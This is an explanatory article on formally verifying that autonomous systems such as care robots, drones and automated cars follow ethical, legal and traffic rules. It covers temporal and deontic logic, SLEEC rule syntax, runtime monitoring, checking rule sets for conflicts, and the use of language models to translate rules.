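# Formal verification of ethical rules in autonomous systems, compared with monitoring, enforcement and testing

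## What it means to verify that a machine follows an ethical rule

Formal verification uses mathematical and logical methods to assess how a system behaves. In its most common form, a program checks every behaviour of the system against a requirement written in logic. Since the early 2010s, researchers have also used these methods to check whether robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents follow explicit ethical, legal and social rules. Engineers can also monitor a system or correct its behaviour while it runs, test it before release, or study its record in use, and each of these methods provides evidence for a different claim.

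*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) defines an autonomous system as one that decides for itself what to do and when to do it. Engineers care about what ordinary software does and when, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that with an autonomous system it is often vital to know why the program chose one action over another.

An ethical rule is an explicit statement of what a system must, may or must not do in a given situation, drawn from ethical, legal or social norms. This breadth matches the field's usage. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik describe machine ethics as the effort to build systems that uphold the ethical, legal and societal norms around them. A system complies when its behaviour agrees with the stated rules, but compliance does not show that the rules are right.

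### A care robot that complies with a bad rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) examines an assistive-care robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments who lives at home. The ALMI project built the prototype on a commercial robot with wheels and an arm. The robot helps its user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and giving reminders of the steps, and it calls emergency support if it detects a fire or finds the user on the floor. Three of its rules come up again below: R1 covers the meal-time reminder, R2 the response to a smoke alarm and R3 the response to a fall.

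R3 requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless that person does not assent, in which case the robot must not call for four minutes. The exception protects the user's autonomy, since someone who has slipped and feels fine may not want an ambulance.

An unconscious user cannot assent, so the exception applies and R3 forbids the call. The ban lapses after four minutes, but R3 still does not require a call, so a robot that stands beside the user for an hour and does nothing complies with R3. Calinescu and colleagues treat this as a fault in the rule because it defeats the robot's safety purpose, and checking the robot against R3 more thoroughly would never expose it.

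### Traces and specifications

To check compliance, an engineer needs a trace and a specification. A trace is the time-ordered list of events and states in one run of a system. A specification is the rule written in a formal language so that every complete trace either satisfies or violates it.

Calinescu and colleagues give a trace from a flawed design of the care robot, in which the engineers had inadvertently prioritized the robot's current task over an emergency. The trace below is rewritten with a clock.

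| Minute | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | Meal time arrives, the user is not busy, and the robot tells the user |
| 1 | The robot is fetching ingredients when it detects a person on the floor |
| 4 | The robot abandons the fetching task |
| 6 | The user assents and the robot calls emergency support |

This trace satisfies R1 because the reminder came in time. It satisfies R2 only because no smoke alarm went off. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and it is a reason to check whether a rule ever applied when a result shows no violation. The trace violates R3 because five minutes passed between the fall and the call.

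A system satisfies a specification when every trace it can produce does. A single violating trace therefore disproves compliance, but compliant traces prove it only if they include every trace the system can produce.

A trace also contains only what the system registers. If the camera misses the person on the floor, no fall event enters the robot's log, so the log satisfies R3. Similarly, Fisher, Dennis and Webster hold that a rescue robot whose sensors miss a survivor under rubble has still decided correctly, given the information it had. Checking whether that information is accurate requires separate evidence.

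### Saying "always", "eventually" and "until"

Ethical rules often contain words about time, and temporal logic gives those words exact meanings. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed its best-known version, linear temporal logic, for checking computer programs. In this logic, a trace is a sequence of states, and each operator specifies the positions in the sequence at which a statement must hold. Later versions add clocks so that a formula can contain a deadline.

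| Operator | Holds at a given moment if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always p, written □p | p is true now and at every later moment | The robot never shares medical data without consent |
| eventually p, written ◇p | p is true now or at some later moment | The robot reminds the user to eat at some point |
| p until q, written p U q | q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that | The robot stays beside the user until help arrives |
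| always p for t minutes, □≤t p | p is true at every moment in the next t minutes | For the next four minutes the robot makes no emergency call |
| eventually p within t minutes, ◇≤t p | p becomes true no later than t minutes from now | The robot calls emergency support within two minutes |
| p until q within t minutes, p U≤t q | q becomes true within t minutes, and p is true until then | The robot stays beside the user until help arrives, which takes at most 15 minutes |

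Useful rules combine operators. For example, R2 becomes □(smokeAlarm → ◇≤2 callSupport), which means that at every moment, if the smoke alarm sounds, a call to emergency support follows within two minutes. Without the outer "always" (□), the formula would cover only an alarm that sounds at the first moment of the run.

Formulas can also mention what a system believes or intends. Fisher, Dennis and Webster checked that whenever the rescue robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. They also checked that once a satellite's controlling program believes the satellite is off its path, the program eventually forms the intention to return.

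Temporal logic separates two kinds of requirement. A safety property states that a bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo it. For example, once the robot has shared medical data without consent, the trace is a violation however it continues. A liveness property states that a good thing eventually happens. No finite record can refute it, because the good thing might still happen. "Until" combines the two. If the robot must stay with the user until help arrives, it must not leave early, and help must eventually arrive.

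Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The robot eventually calls emergency support" is a liveness property, and an observer who has waited a week without a call still cannot declare a violation. If the rule is instead "The robot calls within four minutes", it is a safety property, and the observer can tell whether the robot complied once the four minutes run out. The same distinction applies to R1, which lets the robot postpone a reminder while the user is busy. If the designers require only that the postponed reminder eventually comes, someone watching the robot can never show that it has broken the rule. A model checker, the program that searches all behaviours of a model for a violation, can still determine whether the model meets this requirement, because in a finite model an endless run without a reminder must contain a loop, and the checker can look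 for such loops.

Rules that only prohibit actions are too easy to satisfy. For example, a robot that stays switched off never breaches anyone's privacy. A set of ethical rules therefore also needs some that require action.

### Meeting the rules and having the right ones

Verification checks whether a system meets its rules, while validation checks whether those rules are the right ones. The robot that kept fetching ingredients for three minutes after it detected a fall, and so called for help too late, fails verification whether or not R3 is a good rule. R3 itself fails validation in the case of the unconscious user, even if the robot follows it exactly.

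Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that engineers can implement a stated rule wrongly and that people can state a rule that does not reflect their values. They expect sets of ethical rules to be complex, which leaves room for both kinds of error. Even a fairly simple system for choosing a care robot's actions divided the possible choices into 13 regions, each with its own combination of ethical considerations.

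Evidence that a machine follows its rules is of little use for judging whether the rules are right. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine rules for a humanoid robot that supports patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. To validate the rules, the team interviewed four researchers who had published on rules of this type. One held that a clause against sharing a patient's data without consent expresses a legal requirement, while two read it as a protection of autonomy. The team adopted the first view. To check the implementation, they then ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the software ordered the expected action every time. Those results have no bearing on which reading of the consent clause is right. The interviews are also a weak test of whether the rules suit patients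 and nurses, since all four interviewees were academics from computing-related fields.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, do not believe that asking stakeholders about their values is enough to guarantee that a machine ethics system is correct, and they point to ethical dilemmas that have no agreed solution. Calinescu and colleagues put more weight on process, and theirs brings ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users together before anyone builds the system. If the participants cannot agree on a set of rules, the project stops, which the researchers count as a success. They concede that it is hard to say when a set of rules is sufficient. Software can help by searching the rules for contradictions and, if someone has written down the robot's purpose, for cases in which a rule blocks it. Calinescu and colleagues detect the fault in R3 this way.

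### Five sources of evidence

A proof about a model shows that no behaviour of a mathematical description of the system violates the specification. If a violation exists, a model checker returns a counterexample, such as the trace in which the call came five minutes after the fall. The result applies to the real machine only as far as the description matches it, so Fisher, Dennis and Webster prove what the decision-making program chooses, given its beliefs, and do not claim to prove what then happens in the world.

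In runtime monitoring, a program called the monitor runs alongside the system, reads its trace and reports violations. Monitoring works on the actual machine and needs no model of it, but it checks only the run so far.

Enforcement also intervenes, with an enforcer changing, blocking or adding actions so that the running system satisfies the specification. The enforcer can do this only when it receives the relevant information in time and a compliant action is still available.

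Testers run the system in chosen situations before release, in simulation or physical trials, and compare the results with the rules. If the system fails a test, either the system or the test is faulty. Passing doesn't show that the system will follow the rules in situations the testers didn't think to set up.

The record of deployed systems consists of logs, incident reports and inspections from actual use. It covers real users and surroundings, including situations that no designer foresaw, but any harm it records has already happened.

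These sources overlap. Runtime monitoring often uses the same formal languages as proof. For example, an engineer can give the formula for R2 to a model checker or to a tool that turns it into a monitor. The label "formal" therefore does little to distinguish the methods. They differ mainly in whether the check takes place before or during operation, and whether it covers all behaviours of a model or only those observed.

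| Source of evidence | When the check takes place | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a model | Before operation | All behaviours of the model |
| Runtime monitoring | During operation | The behaviour observed so far |
| Enforcement | During operation | The behaviour observed, with corrections |
| Testing | Before operation | The behaviours that the tests bring about |
| Record of deployed systems | During operation and afterwards | The behaviours that logs and reports capture |

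Suppose a robot is slow to drop a fetching task and call for help when a person falls. A model checker finds the delay at the design stage, provided that the model includes the fetching task. Testers find it if they think to simulate a fall while the robot is fetching something. A monitor reports it after a real person has been on the floor for four minutes. An enforcer could interrupt the task and place the call in time, as long as the robot has detected the fall.

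### How the field developed

The early systems restricted or redirected behaviour and came without proofs. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a component that blocks lethal actions contrary to the laws of war or the rules of engagement. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) described a consequence engine, which simulates the outcomes of a robot's possible actions before the robot picks one. Winfield (2014) added that he and his co-authors did not claim the robot was ethical "in any formal sense". The first proofs about such choices date from 2013 to 2016. Fisher, Dennis and Webster included a proof that the program controlling a simulated unmanned aircraft follows three of the Rules of the Air. *Towards verifiably ethical robot behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied the same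 style of verification to the consequence engine, and *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) extended it to agents that must sometimes choose which principle to break. From 2022 researchers turned to languages for writing the rules, including the "when, then, unless" form that Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced and that R1 to R3 use. In 2026 De Sanctis and colleagues enforced rules of this form on a running robot. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) had already proposed checking ethics at run time for unmanned vehicles.

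## Writing ethical principles as rules a machine can check

R1 to R3 are precise enough to check, but the people who decide how a care robot should behave usually begin with principles such as respect for autonomy. Such a principle contains no event, action or deadline, so no trace can satisfy or violate it. Someone has to derive a rule from it, which involves judgements that later proofs and tests do not check.

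### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a five-stage procedure and applies it to a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers choose the principles that matter in that setting. For each principle they pick a proxy, something concrete that stands in for it, and match the proxies to the robot's capabilities. They use these matches to draft preliminary rules. The group then looks for norms that each rule could undermine, resolves conflicts where it can and adds exceptions, until nobody raises a new concern.

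Calinescu and colleagues derive the exception in R3 in this way.

| Step | Result for R3 |
|---|---|
| Principle | Respect for the user's autonomy |
| Proxy | The user's assent to a call for help |
| Capability | humanAssents, a check that relies on voice recognition |
| Rule | Without assent, the robot does not call for four minutes after a fall |

The proxy humanAssents captures only part of the principle of respect for autonomy. It can only be true or false, and it is false whether the user refuses help, did not hear the question or is unconscious. That principle supports waiting only when the user refuses. Townsend and colleagues accept that rules have this limit in general. A set of rules about privacy, for example, captures only some features of privacy.

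A robot's capabilities limit what its rules can mention, since a robot that cannot detect distress cannot follow a rule about it. Writing the rules can also reveal that the robot needs a new capability. To repair R3, Calinescu and colleagues add a measure called userResponsive, which requires the robot to ask "Are you okay?" and check for an answer. Capabilities also raise their own concerns. Townsend and colleagues note that a camera-based motion sensor threatens privacy more than an infrared one does.

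The main worked example from Townsend and colleagues begins with the rule that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. This serves autonomy but could expose someone who is undressed, so the group adds an exception under which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Because the refusal may upset the user, the group adds a second exception under which the robot opens the curtains if the undressed user is highly distressed. The group also records the effects of each change. Keeping the curtains closed protects privacy but undermines autonomy and psychological health, and opening them for a distressed user has the opposite effects. Other stakeholders could reasonably object to the second exception, because a person in acute distress may later regret having been visible from the street.

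### The syntax of SLEEC rules

Townsend and colleagues wrote their rules in English and called them SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, give the pattern a formal syntax, which they developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. These experts strongly preferred it to an if-then-else notation because they found rules with several exceptions easier to read in it. A rule has the following form, in which the conditions, the time limit and the "unless" line are optional.

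```
when EVENT and CONDITION then RESPONSE within TIME
unless CONDITION then OTHER RESPONSE
```

The table splits the care robot's three rules, as Calinescu and colleagues write them, into their clauses.

| Rule | Clause | What the clause does |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes | Sets a duty with a deadline |
| R1, continued | unless userOccupied then RemindLater | Replaces the duty with a later reminder |
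| R2 | when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | Sets a duty with a deadline and no exception |
| R3 | when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | Sets a duty with a deadline |
| R3, continued | unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | Replaces the duty with a temporary ban |

Names that begin with a capital letter are events, which happen at an instant, and those that begin with a small letter are measures, which are values the robot can look up at any time. A measure can be true or false, a number, or a position on a scale such as light, moderate and strong. A response either requires an event or bans it. Getir Yaman and colleagues require a time limit for every ban, because a single trigger could otherwise disable an action permanently.

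The "unless" clause is a defeater, which De Sanctis and colleagues call a hedge clause. When its condition is met, the clause's own response replaces the normal one or, if it has none, the rule does not apply. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) includes a rule under which a triage robot must examine a patient within 30 minutes "unless patientStressed". Formally, the robot has no duty to examine a stressed patient but may still do so, although many readers would take the rule to mean that it must leave the patient alone. To forbid the examination, the rule would need "then not ExaminingPatient" and a time limit.

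Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, defend this reading with an example. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may then attend remotely.

A rule with several defeaters needs an order of precedence. In the SLEEC language, the last defeater whose condition holds decides the response. Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when an operator starts its camera. If a person is nearby, the drone must fly home instead. If the temperature is above 35°C, it does not have to do either, because the heat suggests a fire and the drone may film freely.

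Troquard and colleagues translate SLEEC rules into classical logic and group the clauses differently. In their translation, a later defeater counts only if all the earlier ones hold too. The table applies both groupings to the drone.

| Situation when the camera starts | Last defeater decides | Later defeaters depend on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody nearby, 35°C or below | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
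| Person nearby, 35°C or below | Fly home | Fly home |
| Person nearby, above 35°C | No duty | No duty |
| Nobody nearby, above 35°C | No duty | Sound the alarm |

The orders give different results only in the last row. They give the same result in every case of the curtains rule, the example Troquard and colleagues use, so testing that rule would not reveal the difference. Troquard and colleagues do mention the other grouping as an alternative. A team that writes its rules with one tool and runs them with another should check which order each tool applies.

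### Translating R3 into temporal logic

In metric temporal logic, the version with timed operators, R3 becomes the following formula, with times in minutes:

□(humanOnFloor → ((humanAssents → ◇≤4 callSupport) ∧ (¬humanAssents → □≤4 ¬callSupport)))

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □( … ) | At every moment of the run, the following holds |
| humanOnFloor → | If the robot detects a person on the floor at that moment, then |
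| humanAssents → ◇≤4 callSupport | if the user assents, the robot calls support at some moment in the next four minutes |
| ∧ | and |
| ¬humanAssents → □≤4 ¬callSupport | if the user does not assent, the robot makes no call at any moment in the next four minutes |

R3 contains "within 4 minutes" twice. The phrase becomes ◇≤4 in the duty to call but □≤4 in the ban, because not calling within four minutes means not calling at any moment of that period. The similar formula ◇≤4 ¬callSupport would require only one moment without a call, and almost every trace contains one.

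The formula also settles points that the English wording leaves open, such as when the robot should read the measure. Here humanAssents is outside the timed operators, so its value at the moment of the fall determines which half applies. In the trace from the flawed design, the robot detected the fall at minute 1 but recorded the user's assent only at minute 6, just before it called. If a missing answer counts as no assent, the exception applies at minute 1, the ban ends at minute 5 and the late call complies. Calinescu and colleagues classify the trace as a violation, which makes sense only if the assent at minute 6 counts as the answer to the fall at minute 1. Whoever writes the formula has to choose between these readings, which determines whether the flawed design passes.

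The translator also has to know how often the trigger occurs. If the robot's software issues HumanOnFloor once per fall, the ban lasts for four minutes. If it issues the event every minute while the person remains on the floor, each new event starts another four-minute ban, and the robot might never call for help if the user does not assent.

### Duties that arise from a breach

Suppose the care robot must never share medical data without the patient's consent and, if it does, must tell the patient within ten minutes. Philosophers call the duty to tell the patient a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only when someone has broken another duty. A good rule language should treat any leak as bad, but a leak the robot doesn't disclose as worse.

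The two duties can be written in temporal logic as □¬share ∧ □(share → ◇≤10 tellPatient), where "share" means sharing data without consent. After any leak, the whole formula is permanently false, whether or not the robot tells the patient. If engineers check the two halves separately, a robot that stays silent violates both, while one that discloses the leak violates only the first. Temporal logic does not rank violations, so engineers have to add that comparison themselves.

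Deontic logic has operators for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). In its standard form, Op is true if p holds in every ideal situation. This definition fails for duties that arise when another duty is broken, such as a robot's duty to tell a patient that it has leaked data. The robot never leaks data in an ideal situation, so "if the robot leaks data, it tells the patient" is true there only because no leak occurs. "If the robot leaks data, it stays silent" is true for the same reason, so the logic makes both obligatory. Roderick Chisholm published the classic puzzle about such duties in 1963. Later systems avoid the problem with conditional obligation. In these systems, O(tellPatient | share) means that the robot tells the patient in the best of the situations where it has leaked data.

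A rulebook ranks rules by priority. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes its use in driving, where a car may have to cross a lane marking to avoid an obstacle. The planner compares possible courses of action and breaks a less important rule to keep a more important one. For the care robot, once the leak has happened, a rulebook ranks disclosing it above staying silent.

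However, someone must supply the ranking. Manas and colleagues report that one version, by Xiao and colleagues, makes every rule comparable with every other. Townsend and colleagues leave their principles unranked because they think a principle's importance depends on the context. Their defeaters set priorities within each rule, so privacy can override autonomy in the curtains rule without overriding it in every other rule.

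The SLEEC language handles missed deadlines with an "otherwise" clause. In another of Getir Yaman and colleagues' rules, the drone must sound its alarm within two seconds of starting to film a person, and otherwise fly home. The clause helps if the loudspeaker is broken. But flying home counts as complying with the rule, so a drone that always did so without ever sounding its alarm would have no violations on record. The grammar Feng and colleagues give allows "otherwise" only after a duty to act, not after a ban, so the data leak needs a separate rule triggered by the leak.

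| Language | How it expresses the case | Leak, then disclosure | Leak, then silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic, one formula | Both duties joined by "and" | Violation | Violation |
| SLEEC | A ban, and a rule triggered by the leak | One rule violated | Both rules violated |
| Deontic logic with conditional obligation | O(¬share) and O(tellPatient \| share) | One duty breached, the other met | Both duties breached |
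| Rulebook | Both rules with a priority order | Preferred once a leak has occurred | Worst outcome |

Deontic logic describes the case most faithfully, but projects often choose a language for its tools. Getir Yaman and colleagues wanted one formalism both for comparing rules with each other and for checking a design against them. They argue that temporal logic directly supports only the second task, so they translate SLEEC rules into tock-CSP, a notation for interacting processes in which a special event marks each unit of time. Their argument does not rule out temporal logic, because a program can also check temporal formulas for contradictions by searching for a trace that satisfies them all.

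Troquard and colleagues choose a simpler approach. They leave out deadlines and represent each obligation as an ordinary true-or-false variable, so a robot can work out its duties with standard logic software. The obligations to open the curtains and to keep them closed are then unrelated variables, so a set of rules can make both true without a contradiction unless someone adds a formula that excludes the combination.

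*How to Formalize Different Types of Norms in Multi-agent Systems* points out that a language may be able to express an obligation with a fixed deadline but not one whose deadline the system has to calculate when the obligation arises.

### Making traffic law measurable

Traffic law already consists of rules, so engineers can skip the derivation from principles. However, legislators wrote it for human readers, and it relies on phrases such as "sufficient distance". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translate German rules for roads with separate carriageways into linear temporal logic. They divide each rule into a premise, which states when it applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. Exceptions go into the premise with a "not" in front of them. The ban on passing another vehicle on the right takes roughly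 this form:

□((¬divergingLane ∧ ¬accelerationLane ∧ ¬denseTraffic ∧ (¬builtUpArea ∨ motorway)) → ¬passOnRight)

The symbol ∨ means "or". The inner brackets reflect the law's exception for built-up areas, which does not extend to motorways. Without them, the ban would apply on every motorway under the usual conventions of logic, even in dense traffic.

Writing the logical structure of a rule is easier than defining its terms. Esterle and colleagues have to give each term a meaning that a computer can evaluate, and most of the thresholds involve a judgement that is not in the statute.

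| Legal requirement | Threshold | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed | At least 10 km/h faster | A court set this figure for trucks, and the researchers apply it to cars |
| Exceptions for dense traffic | At least 8 other vehicles within 20 m | The researchers found no density value that automated vehicles could use and set their own |
| Do not speed up while being overtaken | No acceleration above 0.5 m/s² with a car within 3 m on the left | The law bans any increase in speed, and the formula tolerates small ones |
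| Let vehicles merge in turn where a lane ends | The lane has less than 55 m left on a German road, or 20 m on a Chinese one | The German lane narrows much earlier |
| Keep a "sufficient" distance | Room to stop safely, with a reaction time of one second | The researchers assume how fast the driver reacts and how hard each car can brake |

Small tolerances can add up. A car that accelerates at 0.4 m/s² for ten seconds while another overtakes it gains more than 14 km/h and still complies with the formula.

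The safe distance between two cars can depend heavily on the assumed reaction time and braking. A following car needs a gap of d = vr + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b), where v is its speed, r is its reaction time, u is the speed of the car ahead, and a and b are the maximum decelerations of the following and leading cars. If both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and brake equally hard, the braking terms cancel, and the gap is 30 m for a reaction time of one second and zero for a reaction time of zero. If the following car brakes at 6 m/s² and the one ahead at 8 m/s², the gap with a one-second reaction time rises to about 49 m. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law does not clearly define how to estimate the maximum deceleration, which can change with the road surface. They also found many more violations than an earlier study did, and attribute the difference to including the reaction time.

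Translating a rule into a formula can weaken it or leave part of it out. The law requires a driver who has overtaken to move back to the right as soon as possible. Esterle and colleagues relax this to a ban on moving back before there is a safe distance, so a driver who stays in the left lane for an hour satisfies their version. Their legal analysis also lists an exception for deceleration lanes beside slow traffic, but the formula above has no term for such a lane, so a driver who lawfully uses that exception could count as a violator.

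Esterle and colleagues also found a contradiction in the German traffic code. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers on the main carriageway must let others merge in turn. The code does not list merging in turn as an exception to the right of way. No choice of thresholds can resolve this contradiction, and the researchers call on legislators to clarify the law.

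Other work covers more traffic situations. Manas and colleagues report that Maierhofer and colleagues translated German and international rules on following distance and overtaking on motorways into temporal logic, and later added right of way and traffic lights at urban intersections in metric temporal logic. Every such project has to choose numbers for terms the law leaves vague, so two cars can both follow the traffic rules and still behave differently. Esterle and colleagues acknowledge that legal experts still need to verify their analysis. Manas and colleagues also review work by McLachlan and colleagues, who try to make such verification easier by turning legal text into structured English, then logic, and finally diagrams that both lawyers and engineers can read.

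### What language models add

Feng and colleagues use a language model to supply background knowledge that rule writers leave unstated. For example, when a robot's battery runs low, one rule might require it to mute its notifications and another might require it to send the user a warning. A person would notice that a muted robot cannot deliver the warning, but a checking tool treats the two event names as unrelated labels. GPT-4 correctly suggested that the events contradict each other. The researchers also query the model about whether one event always includes another or must come before it.

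The model's mistakes have different consequences. If it misses a contradiction, the conflict may go unnoticed, and if it reports one that doesn't exist, people waste time on a false alarm. If it wrongly claims that one event includes another, a tool may report a necessary rule as redundant, and someone may delete it. Feng and colleagues therefore run the suggestions through a program that removes logical inconsistencies and ask stakeholders to review the rest. That review is essential because the program cannot catch a false suggestion that is consistent with the others.

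Language models can also interpret legal text directly. Manas and colleagues describe a driving system by Cai and colleagues that retrieves the relevant law and uses a language model to advise the planner, for instance to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. Manas and colleagues regard the approach as experimental.

Anyone who relies on a model to translate rules needs to know how often the translation changes their meaning. If a model translated the ban in R3 as ◇≤4 ¬callSupport, every tool would accept the formula, but it would ban almost nothing. To measure such errors, experts can label a set of traces as compliant or not and count the translated formulas that classify any trace differently. The set has to include traces that distinguish a correct formula from a faulty one. For R3, one of these is a call three minutes after the fall without the user's assent, since the two formulas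 agree on most other traces. An error rate measured on short care-robot rules may not hold for traffic law, which has longer sentences and more exceptions.

People make mistakes when writing and reading formal rules too, and the evidence on how well non-technical experts manage comes from small groups. The evaluation by Feng and colleagues involved five non-technical stakeholders. In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), four stakeholders from different disciplines tried the improved version of a tool for writing and analysing SLEEC rules.

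### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

A perfect translation preserves every omission in the original rule, such as the missing case of an unconscious user in R3. Vague terms can hide similar gaps. The curtains rule depends on whether the user is "highly distressed", and Getir Yaman and colleagues note that a robot may have to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. Whether a user gets the exception then depends on a threshold for those signals, although the stakeholders debated only the term "highly distressed".

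Stakeholders may also disagree about what the rule should be. Townsend and colleagues do not expect discussion to resolve every moral conflict, and they warn that it can reveal deeper disagreement. They ask stakeholders to record where they agree and to set a policy on how to proceed when they cannot resolve a conflict. In their view, this procedure makes the resulting rules legitimate even if some participants would have chosen differently.

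A more basic objection is that no finite set of rules can cover every circumstance. Alan Turing made this point about human conduct in 1950. Townsend and colleagues accept it but reply that a rule need not be complete to be useful. It states what to do by default, and people can add defeaters as they learn of new cases. A rule that contained every exception would be too long for anyone to learn or use. They suggest that people stop refining a rule when further work would no longer increase confidence in it.

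The reply justifies having rules that people can revise, but confidence is a weak test of when to stop. A group can run out of objections because it has covered the important cases or because nobody has thought of the next one, and its members cannot tell which. Revision also comes late if an accident reveals the missing exception. Until then, a missing defeater makes the robot apply a rule where it should not, and a missing rule leaves it free to do anything its other rules allow.

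Some researchers would rather have machines learn norms than have people list them. *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, a review of such methods, argues that specifying every norm by hand is not viable in large and changing environments. A system that learns from behaviour could find exceptions that a committee missed, but it could also mistake common violations for norms. When Esterle and colleagues compared their formulas with recorded traffic, for example, they found that human drivers broke the rules to varying degrees.

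Defeaters also create more work because each one changes when a rule applies, and a change that makes sense within one rule can conflict with another rule. For example, R3's ban on calling conflicts with R2 if a smoke alarm sounds while a user who has declined help is still on the floor.

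## Checking the rules for conflicts and gaps

Suppose a user slips and tells the care robot not to call for help, and one minute later a smoke alarm sounds. R2 requires a call to emergency support by minute 3, but R3 forbids any call until minute 4. No robot design can comply with both rules.

A team that verifies its design without first checking the rules for conflicts may not realise that the fault is in the rules. If its model includes an alarm soon after a fall, every design fails, and the team may keep revising the robot instead of the rules. If the model leaves that situation out, the design passes and the conflict goes unnoticed until it occurs in someone's home. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) therefore treats precise, consistent and complete requirements as a prerequisite for verification.

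### Five faults in a set of rules

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines five faults in a rule set, each in terms of the traces that obey every rule in the set.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | No trace that obeys all the rules ever triggers this one | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after a request |
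| Situational conflict | After some history that broke no rule, triggering this rule makes a violation unavoidable | R2, when an alarm sounds one minute after a fall and the user has declined help |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule allows no new traces | A request requires an immediate signal, and the signal requires open curtains within 20 minutes, so a rule that requires open curtains within 30 minutes of a request adds nothing |
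| Insufficiency | Some trace obeys all the rules but contains behaviour that people want to prevent | "Open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed" removes the duty for an undressed user but still lets the robot open them |
| Over-restrictiveness | No trace that obeys all the rules contains some behaviour the system needs for its purpose | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it cannot stay with the user for 30 minutes |

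The term "vacuous conflict" comes from vacuous satisfaction. A robot can obey both curtain rules in the first row only if nobody ever asks it to open the curtains.

One fault can hide another, so the order of repair matters. In their work with language models, Feng and colleagues recommend fixing vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts, then insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, and redundancy last. Suppose two rules contradict each other whenever a smoke alarm sounds. No compliant trace then contains an alarm, so a checker will report any other rule about alarms as redundant, and someone might delete a rule that the robot needs. The checker will also miss any unwanted behaviour that follows an alarm.

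### Comparing rules in pairs

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a process, a small formal program in the timed notation tock-CSP. The process for R2 restricts nothing until a smoke alarm sounds. It then requires a call to emergency support within two minutes, and afterwards waits for the next alarm. The process for R3 waits for a fall and immediately reads humanAssents. Depending on the value, it either requires a call within four minutes or blocks calls for four minutes.

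Two rules can interfere only if they share an event. Among R1 to R3, only R2 and R3 do, because both mention the call to emergency support. The tool runs their processes in parallel and lets a shared event happen only when both processes allow it. Another process stores the value of each measure so that both rules use the same value. The model checker FDR then explores every sequence of events and clock ticks that the combined process allows. It looks for a deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen. The table shows the steps that lead to the deadlock between R2 and R3.

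| Minute | Event | Process for R2 | Process for R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and does not assent | Restricts nothing | Blocks calls until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Requires a call by minute 3 | Still blocks calls |
| 3 | None | Lets no more time pass before a call | Still blocks calls |

At minute 3, neither a call nor another clock tick can occur. FDR reports the deadlock and returns the trace that led to it.

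Rules without deadlines always allow time to pass, so FDR also looks for states in which time can pass but no event can occur. This check can be stricter than an ordinary reading of the rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues give two rules for a firefighting drone with a low battery. When a person is nearby and the temperature is 33°C, one rule requires the drone to fly home and the other requires it to sound its alarm. Both rules mention both actions, and the process for each rule blocks the other rule's response while it waits for its own. FDR therefore reports a conflict, although a person might expect the drone to do both.

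If a pair of rules has no conflict, FDR checks it for redundancy by testing whether one rule already excludes everything that the other excludes. This misses cases where a rule is redundant only because of two others combined. In the curtains example, the rule about the signal and the rule about opening the curtains after the signal together make the 30-minute rule redundant, but neither does so by itself.

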